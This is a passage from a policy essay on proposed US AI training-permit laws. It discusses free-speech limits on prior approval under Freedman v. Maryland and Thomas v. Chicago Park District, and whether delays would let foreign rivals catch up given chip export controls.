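The SAFE AI Act would create the most work because its tests also cover internal use. But its evaluators would already be inside the companies, so they could test models during development instead of waiting until each one was finished.

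### Free speech and prior permission

American courts are very suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made cinemas submit films to a state board before showing them. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and that to stop a film it must go to court and prove there that the film is not legally protected. Bernstein won his early challenges to encryption licensing partly because the licensing rules lacked these safeguards.

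Nobody knows how far this reasoning extends to AI. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Publishing weights looks more like speech than running a data center does. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large gatherings in its parks without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits had nothing to do with what people would say there. A government could probably use the same argument to defend a training permit that depended on the number of operations. Courts would almost certainly strike down a refusal based on the opinions a model expressed. A refusal based on a model's skill at hacking would be easier to defend than that, but harder than a permit based on the number of operations.

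Congress could reduce the legal risk with published standards, a firm deadline and quick appeals. Anthropic's draft, which leaves the decision to a judge, is close to the procedure in *Freedman*. These safeguards would also limit how long a hold could last, so an American approval law that survived in court would probably cause shorter delays than those European governments imposed on genetically modified crops.

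### Rivals in countries without the rule

Any American rule that slows training would give foreign developers a chance to catch up. Suppose American developers had to wait 30 days for permission before each 120-day round of development, which would cut their pace to 80%. A rival seven months behind, working at the old American pace, would catch up in a little under three years. It would take longer if the rival depended on distilling American models.

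Chip controls are the main reply to this objection. If losing access to overseas data centers did halve the pace of Chinese developers, the American lead would grow even with a 30-day wait before every round. The United States could then require a fairly strict training permit without being overtaken. But the controls would work only while American chips remained clearly better than Chinese ones, and they would give China a stronger reason to improve its own.
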